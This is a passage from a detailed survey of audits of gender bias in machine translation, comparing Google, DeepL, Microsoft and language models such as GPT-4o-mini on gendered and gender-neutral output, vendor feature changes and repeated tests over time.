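The services translated between 93% and 97% of the men correctly. These are the percentages for women:

| Sentences about women | Google | DeepL | Microsoft |
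|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, French into Italian | 33 | 86 | 11 |
| Appearance, Italian into French | 21 | 75 | 16 |
| Competence, French into Italian | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Competence, Italian into French | 18 | 8 | 11 |

DeepL used the correct gender for most women described as beautiful, but for fewer than one in ten described as intelligent. All three services did so poorly with adjectives of competence that their ranking means little. The French-to-Italian scores amount to about five to eight correct sentences out of 73.

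Marzi attributes the errors to training data in which women are too rare. That may be part of the reason, but the results are strikingly poor for sentences in which the article, the adjective, the participle and usually the noun all indicate a woman. The services may have lost this information by translating through English. "Une architecte très intelligente" would become "a very intelligent architect", which doesn't indicate gender. "Très belle" would become "very beautiful", which would still hint at a woman because English speakers seldom say it of men. In November 2019, Rescigno and colleagues had found that "beautiful" made DeepL choose the feminine for most nouns in Italian. They found the same effect in Microsoft, yet Microsoft was correct for only 11% of the women described as beautiful in Marzi's test, so translation through English does not explain every figure.

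All three services turned every male nurse into a woman, translating "un infirmier très beau" as "un'infermiera molto bella". This also suggests that they translate through English, where "nurse" has no gender, and then default to the stereotypical one.

Kappl tested translation from German into seven languages with 288 sentences. Each sentence names a woman and a man, such as "die Managerin" and "der Reiniger" (a male cleaner), and then uses a pronoun for the one whose translation is scored. Each cell gives two accuracy percentages. The first counts unscorable translations as failures, and the second excludes them.

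| From German into | Google | Microsoft | DeepL | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66.8 / 78.0 | 62.0 / 72.7 | 83.1 / 89.7 | 95.8 / 99.0 |
| French | 64.2 / 73.0 | 69.2 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 92.5 | 89.4 / 94.9 |
| Italian | 52.0 / 65.8 | 51.8 / 63.8 | 61.9 / 81.2 | 75.5 / 87.4 |
| Ukrainian | 46.5 / 66.4 | 48.2 / 62.1 | 54.7 / 68.2 | 69.6 / 80.7 |
| Russian | 42.7 / 60.4 | 46.4 / 63.3 | 42.3 / 60.6 | 55.4 / 66.5 |
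| Arabic | 55.2 / 67.4 | 54.0 / 66.0 | – | 83.3 / 88.9 |
| Hebrew | 64.5 / 72.9 | 65.4 / 77.2 | – | 78.1 / 84.0 |

Among the three main vendors, DeepL came first in four of the five languages it could translate into at the time, whether or not unscorable translations are counted as failures. Microsoft led in the fifth, Russian. Google and Microsoft were as evenly matched as in 2019. Microsoft was ahead of Google in four of the seven languages if unscorable translations count as failures, and Google was ahead in four if they do not, because the two swap places in Ukrainian. Google and DeepL also swap places in Russian, but only by fractions of a point.

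SYSTRAN was weak throughout the 2019 test, but in Kappl's test it reached 94.1% from German into Spanish, 11 points above DeepL, and it also beat DeepL in Italian. It did poorly in the Slavic and Semitic languages. Kappl describes SYSTRAN as a mixture of grammatical rules and statistics, and suggests that the rules may help preserve gender from German into the Romance languages but are harder to write for the others.

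Kappl argues that the errors must come from the models and their training data, because the German sentences are clear. Translation through English would also explain the errors. "Die Managerin" would become "the manager", leaving only "she" to show which of the two people is a woman, as in the English WinoMT sentences. An auditor could look for signs of this by using the same service to translate the sentences from German into English and then, in a separate request, from English into Spanish. If the results matched the direct translations almost word for word, including the errors, the service probably translates through English.

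### Services compared with language models

GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, came first in every language in Kappl's test under both scoring rules. With unscorable translations excluded, its lead over the best of the three main vendors ranged from 2.4 points in French to 21.5 in Arabic. Its results for women and men were also closer. Averaged over the five languages that DeepL covered, ΔG was 3.9 points for GPT-4o-mini, 9.3 for DeepL, 16.9 for Google and 17.8 for Microsoft.

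Its stereotype gap was small in most languages, but in Russian the model was 15.5 points less accurate on sentences that matched the stereotype. Kappl suspects that it had too little Russian data because OpenAI does not serve users in Russia, but the test does not support that explanation over others.

These sentences all had a correct answer, but language models have shown no such advantage when the gender is unspecified. *Translate With Care* (2025) tested Google Translate and GPT-4 on translation into English from languages without gendered pronouns. In the sentences designed to reveal bias, which gave no indication of gender, Google used "he" 75.3% of the time and "she" 19.5%. GPT-4 had a similar preference. For leadership and other traditionally masculine activities, Google chose men five to six times as often as women, and GPT-4 four to five times as often.

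#### One sentence or thirty at a time

The way an auditor sends text can affect a language model's translations more than a translation service's. For *Does AI Reflect Human Behaviour?*, Smacchia, Za and Arenas (2023) wrote 30 Italian sentences about ten jobs, five held mostly by women and five mostly by men. None of the sentences gave the worker's gender, because Italian allows a sentence to omit its subject, but the English translations needed a pronoun. They translated the sentences with the three vendors' APIs and with two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003. They sent the sentences one at a time, together as one text, and in a document.

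Their percentages correspond to these numbers of feminine translations, out of the 15 sentences about jobs held mostly by women:

| | Google | Microsoft | DeepL | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| All as one text | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| In a document | 1 | 8 | 15 | – | 0 |

For jobs held mostly by men, all three services used the masculine almost every time, whichever method the researchers chose. With single sentences, DeepL produced the most feminine forms, followed by Google and then Microsoft, but DeepL and Microsoft differed by only four sentences. In a document, Google dropped to one feminine translation.

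GPT-3.5 Turbo did not accept documents, so the researchers gave it the sentences one at a time in a continuous chat. The 15 sentences about mostly female jobs came first, and the model used the feminine for all of them. It then kept using the feminine for 11 of the 15 sentences about mostly male jobs, including truck drivers and bricklayers. It had used no feminine forms when it received the sentences as one text.

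Smacchia and colleagues call this tendency to stick with one gender "converging bias", but it may not always be bias. A reader who sees several Italian sentences in a row with no stated subject will assume they describe the same person, and a translator who switched from "she" to "he" halfway through would seem to have made a mistake. Sending one sentence per request therefore matters even more with a language model.

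They also asked Italian speakers to fill in the missing English words themselves. The 42 people whose answers they used chose the feminine 55% of the time for the mostly female jobs and 14% for the mostly male ones. The five tools averaged 54% and 6%. The tools were therefore close to people on the mostly female jobs but chose the feminine less often on the mostly male ones, though the test covered few people and few jobs.

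#### The Basque tests of 2026

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) made the most recent comparison, *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, which tests translation from Basque, a language with no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. They translated WinoMT into Basque, corrected the translation by hand and removed duplicates, since English sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" become identical in Basque. This left 1,827 sentences in which every occupation could belong to a woman or a man.

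They had 15 systems translate the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of those also translated them into French. Of the three main services, they tested only Google Translate, through its API. The other systems included three Basque services and the language models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4 to find the occupations in the translations, and it was 95.5% accurate at this in a hand check of 100 sentences.

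Every system favoured the masculine in both languages. Murillo and colleagues also tested whether the systems used the feminine more often for occupations with more women. For each system, they calculated the correlation between how often it used the feminine for an occupation and the share of women in that occupation in the Basque Country. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

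| | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200, an open translation model | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Google ranks ahead of Claude and DeepSeek and behind GPT-5 here, but this is not a ranking from most to least biased. A system can have a high correlation and still use few feminine forms, as long as most of them go to jobs with many women. A system that gave half of all engineers and half of all nurses the feminine form would have no correlation, although many people would consider it the fairest.

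The researchers therefore also compared how often the systems used the masculine for each job with the share of men who do it. For housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, the masculine appeared about 24 times as often as employment figures would predict. This ratio is large partly because the predicted rate is so low. Using the masculine half the time would already be 14 times the predicted rate. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine, and their use of the feminine exceeded women's actual share of the job by less than a fifth.

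Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, which few audits do. Basque does not mark gender, so a translation into Basque cannot use the wrong form, but its quality could still depend on whether the source describes a woman or a man. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from an existing test of translation quality. Google's quality scores for the two versions differed by less than a point. Only one difference was statistically significant, a 0.85-point advantage for the masculine version on one of two measures when the source was Spanish. There is therefore little sign that Google translates sentences about women less well, and its harm in this language comes almost entirely from which gender it chooses.

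#### Does the type of model matter?

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* tested whether language models are inherently better at handling gender, as GPT-4o-mini's success could suggest. It used open models instead of commercial services, translating from English into Italian, and compared three related language models of equal size with three models built specifically for translation. Besides WinoMT accuracy, it used a stricter measure based on pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", where a model gets credit only if it gets both right. A model that always follows the stereotype, or always uses the masculine, would score zero.

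| Model | WinoMT accuracy | Both sentences right |
|---|---|---|
| *Language models* | | |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% |
| *Translation models* | | |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% |

The best translation model, mBART, narrowly beat the best language model on both measures. Results varied far more within each group than between these two models, so the type of model explains little of the variation.

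TowerBase is Llama 2 with additional training on ordinary text and translations, which did not improve its handling of gender. TowerInstruct is TowerBase with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women from 22.6% to 52.0% but lowered accuracy for men from 78.4% to 72.9%. When the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they", so that the sentence no longer gave the person's gender, the masculine share of the gendered translations fell from 86% to 75%.

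These language models have only seven billion parameters, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so larger and newer models may well do better. But the results suggest that a service won't necessarily translate references to women more accurately after its vendor moves it to a language model.

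## Audits of gender-neutral and non-binary language

Measures that count only masculine and feminine translations can miss differences in how often services use neutral wording. Suppose two services each translate 100 ambiguous English sentences into German. One makes every person masculine, while the other finds neutral wording for 90 people and makes the remaining ten masculine. The feminine share, which leaves out neutral translations, is 0% for both. A test that searches for one masculine and one feminine word also can't score neutral translations, because they contain neither word. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024), which tests the gender of adjectives in dialogue, includes labels for neutral translations in its data but covers only masculine and feminine ones in its analysis.

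Gender-fair language is the umbrella term for wording that avoids using the masculine for everyone. It can be gender-neutral, which means that it does not indicate gender, or gender-inclusive, which means that it makes several genders visible. German has many such forms. Most of these examples come from a longer list by Link (2025), in *Lost in translation?*:

| Form | "The teachers" | People it refers to |
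|---|---|---|
| Generic masculine | die Lehrer | men, or by convention everyone |
| Pair form | die Lehrerinnen und Lehrer | women and men |
| Capital I | die LehrerInnen | women and men |
| Participle | die Lehrenden ("those teaching") | anyone |
| Neutral noun | die Lehrkräfte ("teaching staff") | anyone |
| Gender star | die Lehrer\*innen | women, men and non-binary people |

Participles work better in the plural because the article shows gender in the singular ("der Lehrende", "die Lehrende"). The capital I dates from 1981 and later drew criticism for covering only women and men. The gender star and a variant with a colon ("Lehrer:innen") are meant to include non-binary people. The Council for German Orthography does not recognise these characters as a core part of German spelling, and some politicians want to ban them. A vendor might therefore have reasons to avoid "Lehrer\*innen" that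 do not apply to "Lehrkräfte".

### "They" and newly coined pronouns

In *What about em?* (July 2023), Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handle English pronouns other than "he" and "she". The paper does not give the date when they collected the translations. They accessed Google Translate through Google Sheets and noticed that the website sometimes translated differently.

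One audit used 20 sentence templates, half adapted from WinoMT and half simpler, such as "Liam lost [pronoun] phone". Each was filled with eight sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they", the newly coined "xe", "ey" and "vam", an emoji and the digit 0. With a few extra sentences for "themself", this made 164 sentences. The services translated them into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, except that DeepL did not offer Farsi.

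Native speakers judged whether each translation was grammatical and whether it kept the meaning, both with and without considering the pronoun. They also noted whether the service had translated, copied or dropped the pronoun. A second person checked 50 German and 50 Italian translations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for German and 0.69 for Italian, which is respectable for judgments of this kind.

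Unfamiliar pronouns also led to errors in the rest of the sentence. The share of grammatical translations was 16 percentage points lower for the worst-handled type of pronoun than for "he" and "she". The share that kept the meaning was 13 points lower when the judges ignored the pronoun and up to 47 points lower when they considered it. One service translated "Olivia found eir ring" as "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", as if "Eir" were a kind of ring. Even with the familiar "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

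The services translated "he", "she" and "they" about 90% of the time, but copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" unchanged in about 58% of cases, the emoji pronoun in 68% and the digit pronoun in 74%. Lauscher and colleagues did not automatically count copying as an error, because it may be the best way to respect a pronoun that has no equivalent.

When the services translated "they" with an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral 65% of the time. The services chose a gendered pronoun in 56% of their translations of "xe" or "ey". DeepL translated the largest share of pronouns (65%) and Google copied the largest share (43%). Neither figure shows which service did better, because a translated pronoun can misgender someone and a copied one can make the sentence unreadable.

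A smaller test in the opposite direction suggests that the target language is not the only obstacle. The gender-neutral Danish pronoun "hen" is easy to translate into English as "they". The test used 48 Danish sentences with "han" (he), "hun" (she) or "hen". None of the services appears to have translated "hen" as "they", and about 72% of the translations of "hen" used "he".

### English nouns in gender-fair German

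In *Sparks of Fairness*, Lardelli, Dill and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the three services could serve as dictionaries of gender-fair German. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they took 115 nouns for people, such as "counsellor", "donor" and "reader", from a community-made dictionary and entered the English words on the services' websites. They counted every translation shown, including the alternatives.

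They began with the first 20 nouns on all three services. Gender-fair forms here are neutral and inclusive forms together, and the percentages follow from the published counts:

| | Translations shown | Masculine | Gender-fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, singular | 52 | 62% | 4% |
| Microsoft, singular | 32 | 78% | 9% |
| DeepL, singular | 76 | 64% | 4% |
| Google, plural | 26 | 73% | 4% |
| Microsoft, plural | 37 | 78% | 22% |
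| DeepL, plural | 72 | 60% | 32% |

The researchers then dropped Google and Microsoft because the alternatives those services offered were usually masculine. The counts support this better for Google than for Microsoft. Of Microsoft's 37 plural translations, 6 (16%) were neutral, slightly more than DeepL's 13%. The paper reports DeepL's plural results as 14% inclusive and 9% neutral, but those figures are counts of translations, and the correct percentages are 19% and 13%. The inputs also differed, because Google and Microsoft gave only one translation for "the counsellor" and the researchers removed the article for those two services to obtain alternatives.

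These are DeepL's results for all 115 nouns:

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 285 (66%) | 279 (67%) |
| Feminine | 79 (18%) | 9 (2%) |
| Gender-inclusive | 6 (1%) | 45 (11%) |
| Gender-neutral | 17 (4%) | 62 (15%) |
| Wrong | 44 (10%) | 20 (5%) |

The masculine share was about the same in both columns, but gender-fair forms rose from 5% in the singular to 26% in the plural. This is partly because a plural such as "die Reisenden" ("the travellers") has the same form for all genders. The researchers also point to German administrative writing, where gender-fair plurals are common. Of the 45 inclusive plurals, 22 had a capital I, 19 were pair forms and 4 had a slash ("Blogger/innen"). None had a gender star, so they all referred only to women and men.

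The 67% is a share of everything DeepL displayed, which was between three and four translations per noun. It does not mean that a third of the nouns had a main translation that avoided the masculine. Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024), in *Building Bridges*, tested 115 nouns from the same dictionary, apparently the same ones, through the APIs and counted one translation for each. They give no collection date, but published the results in June 2024:

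| Masculine translations of 115 nouns | DeepL | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | 108 (94%) | 107 (93%) |
| Plural | 106 (92%) | 105 (91%) |

DeepL's share of masculine translations rises from about 67% to more than 90% when only one translation is counted instead of all of them, which removes most of its apparent advantage over Google.

*Building Bridges* also tested DeepL on plural nouns in 433 passages from Wikipedia and the European Parliament. Seventy-five translations (17%) were neutral and two were inclusive. Most of the neutral translations were of nouns that have a common neutral plural in German, such as "travellers" and "respondents". Context therefore did little to make DeepL produce neutral wording for other nouns.

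### From gender-fair German into Italian and English

When the source text is already gender-fair, a translation may or may not preserve that wording. Link tested this with 24 versions of one German sentence, "The teacher explains the topic to the student". The versions used neutral nouns, pair forms, the capital I, the star and the colon, in the singular and plural and with definite and indefinite articles.

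The study appeared in the journal *Linguistik online* in 2025. Link does not date the translations, but last consulted the web sources in March of that year. DeepL, Google and Bing received the sentences alone, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini received them with a plain request to translate. Link classified each translation by whether it reflected the gender-fair form fully, partly or not at all:

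| Fully / partly / not at all | Into Italian | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0 / 4 / 20 | 0 / 1 / 23 |
| Google | 0 / 4 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 24 |
| Bing | 0 / 4 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 24 |
| ChatGPT | 15 / 9 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 14 |
| Copilot | 10 / 5 / 9 | 8 / 7 / 9 |
| Gemini | 8 / 7 / 9 | 5 / 10 / 9 |

None of the three translation services fully preserved any of the forms. Their partial successes in Italian came from "l'insegnante" ("the teacher"), which happens not to show gender, and the services still made the student masculine. Google Translate often responded to the star or colon with "Did you mean Lehrerinnen?", treating it as a typing error.

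The chatbots did much better, especially with forms that name women and men, but they were less reliable with gender-neutral and non-binary forms. Copilot described one translation as gender-neutral although it combined masculine and feminine articles with the masculine noun "studente". When Link explicitly asked for translations that include non-binary people, ChatGPT used "ə" as a gender-free Italian ending but kept masculine and feminine articles beside it. Gemini produced a fully neutral translation, "Chi insegna spiega l'argomento a chi studia" ("Whoever teaches explains the topic to whoever studies").

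The Italian results are convincing evidence that the two groups differ, but 24 versions of one sentence are weak evidence about other texts, and only one person classified them. The English results depend on a debatable standard. Link counted "The teachers explain the topic to the students" as a failure because the reader can no longer tell that the German writer made a deliberate choice. But the sentence is natural English and includes everyone. An auditor who checked only whether the translation avoided assigning a gender would have given all three services a perfect score.

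### What is the right translation of an ambiguous sentence?

The disagreement is greater when the source leaves gender ambiguous and the target language marks it. For example, "The assistant finished the work" has at least three defensible kinds of German translation.

*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) argues for neutral wording because it does not assign a gender that the source leaves open. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* makes the same argument and adds that a service should keep the gender when the source specifies it. Its test set therefore has 750 sentences with ambiguous gender and 750 with unambiguous gender for each target language. Without the unambiguous sentences, a service could score well by removing gender everywhere, including from sentences about a particular woman.

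Neutral wording can sound forced, and there is rarely one correct version. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences in German for *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, they produced identical solutions in only 9.3% of cases, so a program cannot score a service by comparing its output with a single reference translation. Neutral wording also does not suit everyone. *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) criticises studies of ambiguous sentences for overlooking cases that require a specific gender other than masculine or feminine.

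A neutral translation may also be an accident. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, examined how 21 systems translated English adjectives into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. Even when the text made the person's gender clear, 39% of the Spanish adjectives were neutral, because words such as "arrogante" have the same form for women and men. They therefore measured the change:

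neutral response = neutral share when gender is unknown − neutral share when gender is known

When the gender was unknown only because the text used "I" or "you", the neutral response stayed within three points of zero for every system and language. When the text used "they", the neutral response rose clearly in only five combinations of system and language. The largest rise, from 22% to 40%, was for the language model Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, and came mostly from endings that show both a masculine and a feminine option. The data do not name the commercial translation services.

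Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, propose producing every grammatically correct gendered version and letting the user choose. Google's website does this for some inputs. When Dawkins and colleagues tried it in Spanish, the site offered masculine and feminine variants but never a neutral one. A choice between two forms still excludes people who want neither. It also requires a screen and a user with time to choose, so it helps little with translated web pages or long documents.

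Lauscher and colleagues surveyed people affected by pronoun translation, with 44 participants in the main phase in summer 2022. The most popular policy was to use a target-language pronoun that matches the person's identity, but many participants wanted to avoid pronouns altogether, and there was no consensus. When translating "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", some German speakers repeated Liam's name, while others wrote "die Person", used the new pronoun "dey" or left the pronoun out. The researchers recommend letting users set a preference, and avoiding gendered wording when users can't set one. A preference setting only helps if the user knows how the person wants to be described.

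*FairQE* (2026), a system that uses language models to rate translations, has a rule that masculine, feminine and neutral translations of a gender-ambiguous sentence are all valid and that the choice of gender must not affect the score. This is reasonable for rating a single translation, but it cannot show whether a translator defaults to the masculine.

The ranking of services can reverse depending on which kind of output an audit treats as ideal. In this invented example, three services each translate 100 ambiguous sentences. Service A returns 80 masculine and 20 feminine forms. Service B shows both forms for 70 sentences and only the masculine for 30. Service C returns 40 neutral and 60 masculine forms. Service B ranks above Service C if the audit counts translations that show both forms, but below it if the audit counts neutral ones.

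| What counts as a success | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any grammatical form | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A neutral form | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Both masculine and feminine | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| The form the user wants, if that is the feminine | 20% | 70% | 0% |

The last row holds only if none of the services has a gender setting. With a setting that worked perfectly, any of them could reach 100% without changing its default output. Since Google shows pairs of translations on its website and Microsoft offers a gender setting in its API, an auditor's choice of target may favor the vendor whose design suits it.

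An audit's scores can depend heavily on which translations it counts as correct. In February 2025, Hackenbuchner and colleagues tested 30 sentences such as "The assistant finished their work". They accepted only neutral translations of these, although they had accepted masculine and feminine translations of "The assistant finished the work". By that standard, DeepL succeeded in German with 7% of the sentences and Google with 3%. If every translation with a clear masculine, feminine or neutral form counted, the same output would score 87% for DeepL and 77% for Google. The stricter rule also depends on "their" referring to the assistant. If the assistant finished other people's work, a gendered noun is no worse than in the sentence without "their".

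## Repeating an audit after the services have changed

Translation services change so often that an audit's scores soon apply only to a version that is no longer available. To find out whether a service has become less biased, an auditor has to test it again and work out how much of any difference in the scores comes from the service and how much from the test.

### What the vendors changed

Some changes since 2018 let users choose between masculine and feminine forms. Others replaced the translation model, which can change how a service handles gender even if nobody intended that.

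| Date | Change | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Google shows feminine and masculine translations | website: single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish; sentences from Turkish into English |
| April 2020 | Google adds languages and a new method | English into Spanish; Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish into English |
| March 2023 | Bing shows feminine and masculine translations | Bing's search and translator pages: English into Spanish, French and Italian |
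| July 2024 | DeepL releases a translation model built on a large language model | API customers could select model types from November 2024 |
| March 2025 | DeepL's Clarify feature asks users about gender | DeepL's translator, for paying subscribers: English and German |
| September 2025 | Microsoft previews language-model translation with a gender setting | API; general release in June 2026 |
| December 2025 | Google Translate starts using Gemini | app and website, in the United States and India: English and nearly 20 other languages |

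According to Google's announcement, the 2018 launch covered only the website. To offer pairs of feminine and masculine translations for single words, Google added gender labels to a dictionary. Sentences were harder, and Melvin Johnson, a Google engineer, explained the method for Turkish in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018). A classifier first detected whether a sentence left gender open, which Google estimated was true of about 10% of Turkish queries. If the sentence did, the system requested a feminine, a masculine and a default translation. It then checked that the feminine and masculine versions differed only in gender. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw only the default. Because of this strict check, users got a pair for only about 60% of the queries that should have had one.

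*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the improved method, which starts with an ordinary translation. If that translation adds a gender the source does not specify, a second model rewrites it for the other gender. Google trained this second model on English sentences with the pronouns swapped, using a language model to decide, for instance, whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

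Google measured the result as "bias reduction", the relative fall in how often the service chose a gender when the source didn't specify one. A fall from 90% of neutral sentences to 45% would be a 50% reduction. Google reported a 60% reduction for the old Turkish system, 95% for its replacement and at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. These figures count a sentence as unbiased if the service showed both a feminine and a masculine translation, whichever one the model would have chosen on its own. Prates and colleagues had tested several of these languages through the API in 2018. Anyone who repeated their test through the API in mid-2020 would probably have missed the improvement, because the API still returned a single translation.

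Eva Vanmassenhove, who later co-wrote the November 2019 comparison of the three websites, pointed out another limit soon after the 2018 launch. She told Slator, a news site for the language industry, that "I am a nurse" would still become feminine in French and Spanish, and "I am a surgeon" masculine. The pairs for those languages covered only single words.

### Google Translate two years later

About two years after the launch, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril tested Google Translate for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. His article, *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, reports 440 translations of 11 occupations between German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish. That total is consistent with translating a masculine and a feminine form of each occupation in all 20 directions between the five languages.

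Google got 182 of the 440 translations wrong, or 41%. The vast majority of the errors turned feminine forms into masculine ones, so Google must have failed on more than half of the 220 feminine inputs. For example, the German "die Präsidentin" (a female president) became the Italian "il presidente" (a male president). One error in the other direction turned "der Krankenpfleger" (a male nurse) into the French "l'infirmière" (a female nurse). Google had marked 68 of the wrong translations as "verified", a label it said it gave when several volunteers agreed that a translation was correct.

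A Google spokesperson confirmed that Google Translate often translated through English because it lacked examples in other language pairs, and that this could remove a word's gender. Translating through English therefore probably caused many of Google's errors between French and Italian in Marzi's test of February 2021.

The 41% does not measure how well the 2018 change worked, because the change never applied to translation between these five languages. It did apply to English into French, which Kayser-Bril also tested. Google Translate gave both "le développeur" and "la développeuse" for "developer", but only the masculine for "the developer" and "the developer is a woman".

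### From paired translations to language models

Bing gave a single translation for every sentence until March 2023. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) describes a rewriting method similar to Google's, plus a step that identifies the people whose gender the sentence already gives. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", the lawyer is a woman, so only "driver" needs both a feminine and a masculine translation.

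DeepL's nearest equivalent is Clarify, which reached users in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). It prompts users about ambiguities in a text, including dates and idioms. DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* gives the example of "lawyer", for which German has masculine, feminine and gender-neutral terms. In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, a product designer recalls that users had often raised gender in their feedback. An engineer in the same article describes the translation and the questions as largely separate processes. If so, the translation users see before answering may be as masculine as it was before Clarify.

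DeepL had moved to a large language model the previous summer, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *DeepL, long a leader in translation tech, finally embraces LLMs*. In blind tests of German and English, DeepL found the new model's quality 1.4 times better than the old one's, but a test of general quality can miss a change in how a system translates gender. Microsoft began its move with a preview, described in *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)* (Doss, 2025), and announced the general release the following June (Microsoft, 2026).

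When Google added Gemini to Google Translate, it promised better handling of idioms, local expressions and slang, but did not mention gender. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* dates that release to December 2025 and reports another Gemini-based update on 26 February 2026. Because the December release began in the United States and India, people using the website on the same day in Chicago and Berlin may have used different models.

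Announcements are an incomplete record of model changes. DeepL deploys new models continuously. It upgraded the model behind its quality setting in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, with another upgrade planned for June. When API customers wondered why they had received no notice of the switch to a new default model, DeepL answered that it was an upgrade rather than a withdrawal. The only reliable way to find out whether such an upgrade changed how DeepL translates gender is to submit the same sentences before and after it.

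### Evidence from repeated tests

The largest collection of repeated tests, *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), covers tasks other than translation, including recognising spoken commands, judging whether reviews were positive and listing the objects in photographs. It contains 1,761,417 predictions, collected by sending the same recordings, images and texts to APIs from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and other companies at intervals between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed for more than 60% of the 63 combinations of an API and a test set.

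Some APIs got worse. Microsoft's accuracy on recordings of spoken digits fell from 82.7% in 2020 to 78.3% in 2022. The accuracy of an image-tagging API from the start-up EPixel fell by more than 20% on one set of photographs, leaving it behind Google's, which it had beaten in 2020. Others, such as Baidu's API for judging reviews, gave identical predictions every time.

Many individual predictions could change even when average accuracy stayed steady. IBM's accuracy on the 2,000 recordings of digits rose from 74.7% to 78.0% between 2020 and 2021, a net gain of 66 recordings, but 412 of its predictions changed. Some changes corrected an error, some introduced one, and others replaced one wrong digit with another. Google became much more accurate on the same recordings, but the gap between speakers with different accents grew. But across the whole collection, Chen and colleagues found that such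 gaps between groups were fairly consistent over time.

These results cannot show how often translation services change. In a smaller study, *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*, Barclay and Sami of Edinburgh Napier University found a change in how DeepL's API handled gender. They repeated an experiment by Treude and Hata that used 56 English sentences about a woman at work, such as "As a software engineer, she performs support tasks." DeepL translated each sentence into Finnish, which has the same pronoun for everybody, and then back into English, where it usually had to choose a pronoun again. Each dataset contains 100 round trips per sentence, 5,600 in total. Treude and Hata's files date from March 2023, and Barclay and Sami collected theirs in June and October.

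| Pronoun in the final English | March 2023 | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4,490 | 4,491 | 4,540 |
| he/she | 842 | 849 | 813 |
| he or she | 0 | 0 | 234 |
| she | 240 | 244 | 3 |
| other or none | 28 | 16 | 10 |

Almost nothing changed between March and June. By October, DeepL had nearly stopped using "she" and was using "he or she" about as often as it had used "she" before. Barclay and Sami think DeepL probably added a rule that favours "he or she", although further training could have had the same effect.

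Whether DeepL became less biased depends on the measure. The feminine share, which counts only "he" and "she", fell from 5.1% to less than 0.1%. The share of translations that named both genders rose from 15.0% to 18.7%. Barclay and Sami say the change arguably reduced bias, because "he or she" covers both women and men. But "he" also became slightly more common, so the new wording replaced "she", and DeepL still defaulted to the masculine.

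The study also shows how much the output varied within a single dataset. If DeepL returned "he" for 80 of a sentence's 100 round trips and "she" for 20, then 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs of results would differ, or 32%. Barclay and Sami calculated this proportion for every sentence and rescaled it to a maximum of 1. Their October average, converted back, is about 26%. Two auditors who each ran the same sentence through one round trip that month would therefore have got different pronouns roughly a quarter of the time, even with no change in the service. A single translation may vary less, since each round trip involves two.

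Barclay and Sami recommend this measure of variation because it remained stable. Its values for individual sentences in March and October correlated at 0.94, compared with 0.09 for the number of times each sentence produced "she". That stability is a drawback in a repeat audit. A sentence with 80 "he" and 20 "he or she" also scores 32%, so an auditor who tracked only this measure would not have noticed that "she" had disappeared.

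### Why scores from different papers do not measure change

Without repeated tests, published scores from separate audits give only tentative evidence of change. For English to German, Google scored 59.4% in the 2019 audit by Stanovsky and colleagues, and 72.3% on the sentences without added adjectives in the July 2020 test by Troles and Schmid. Microsoft scored 74.1% and 78.4%. Both services seem to have improved, Google by a wide margin.

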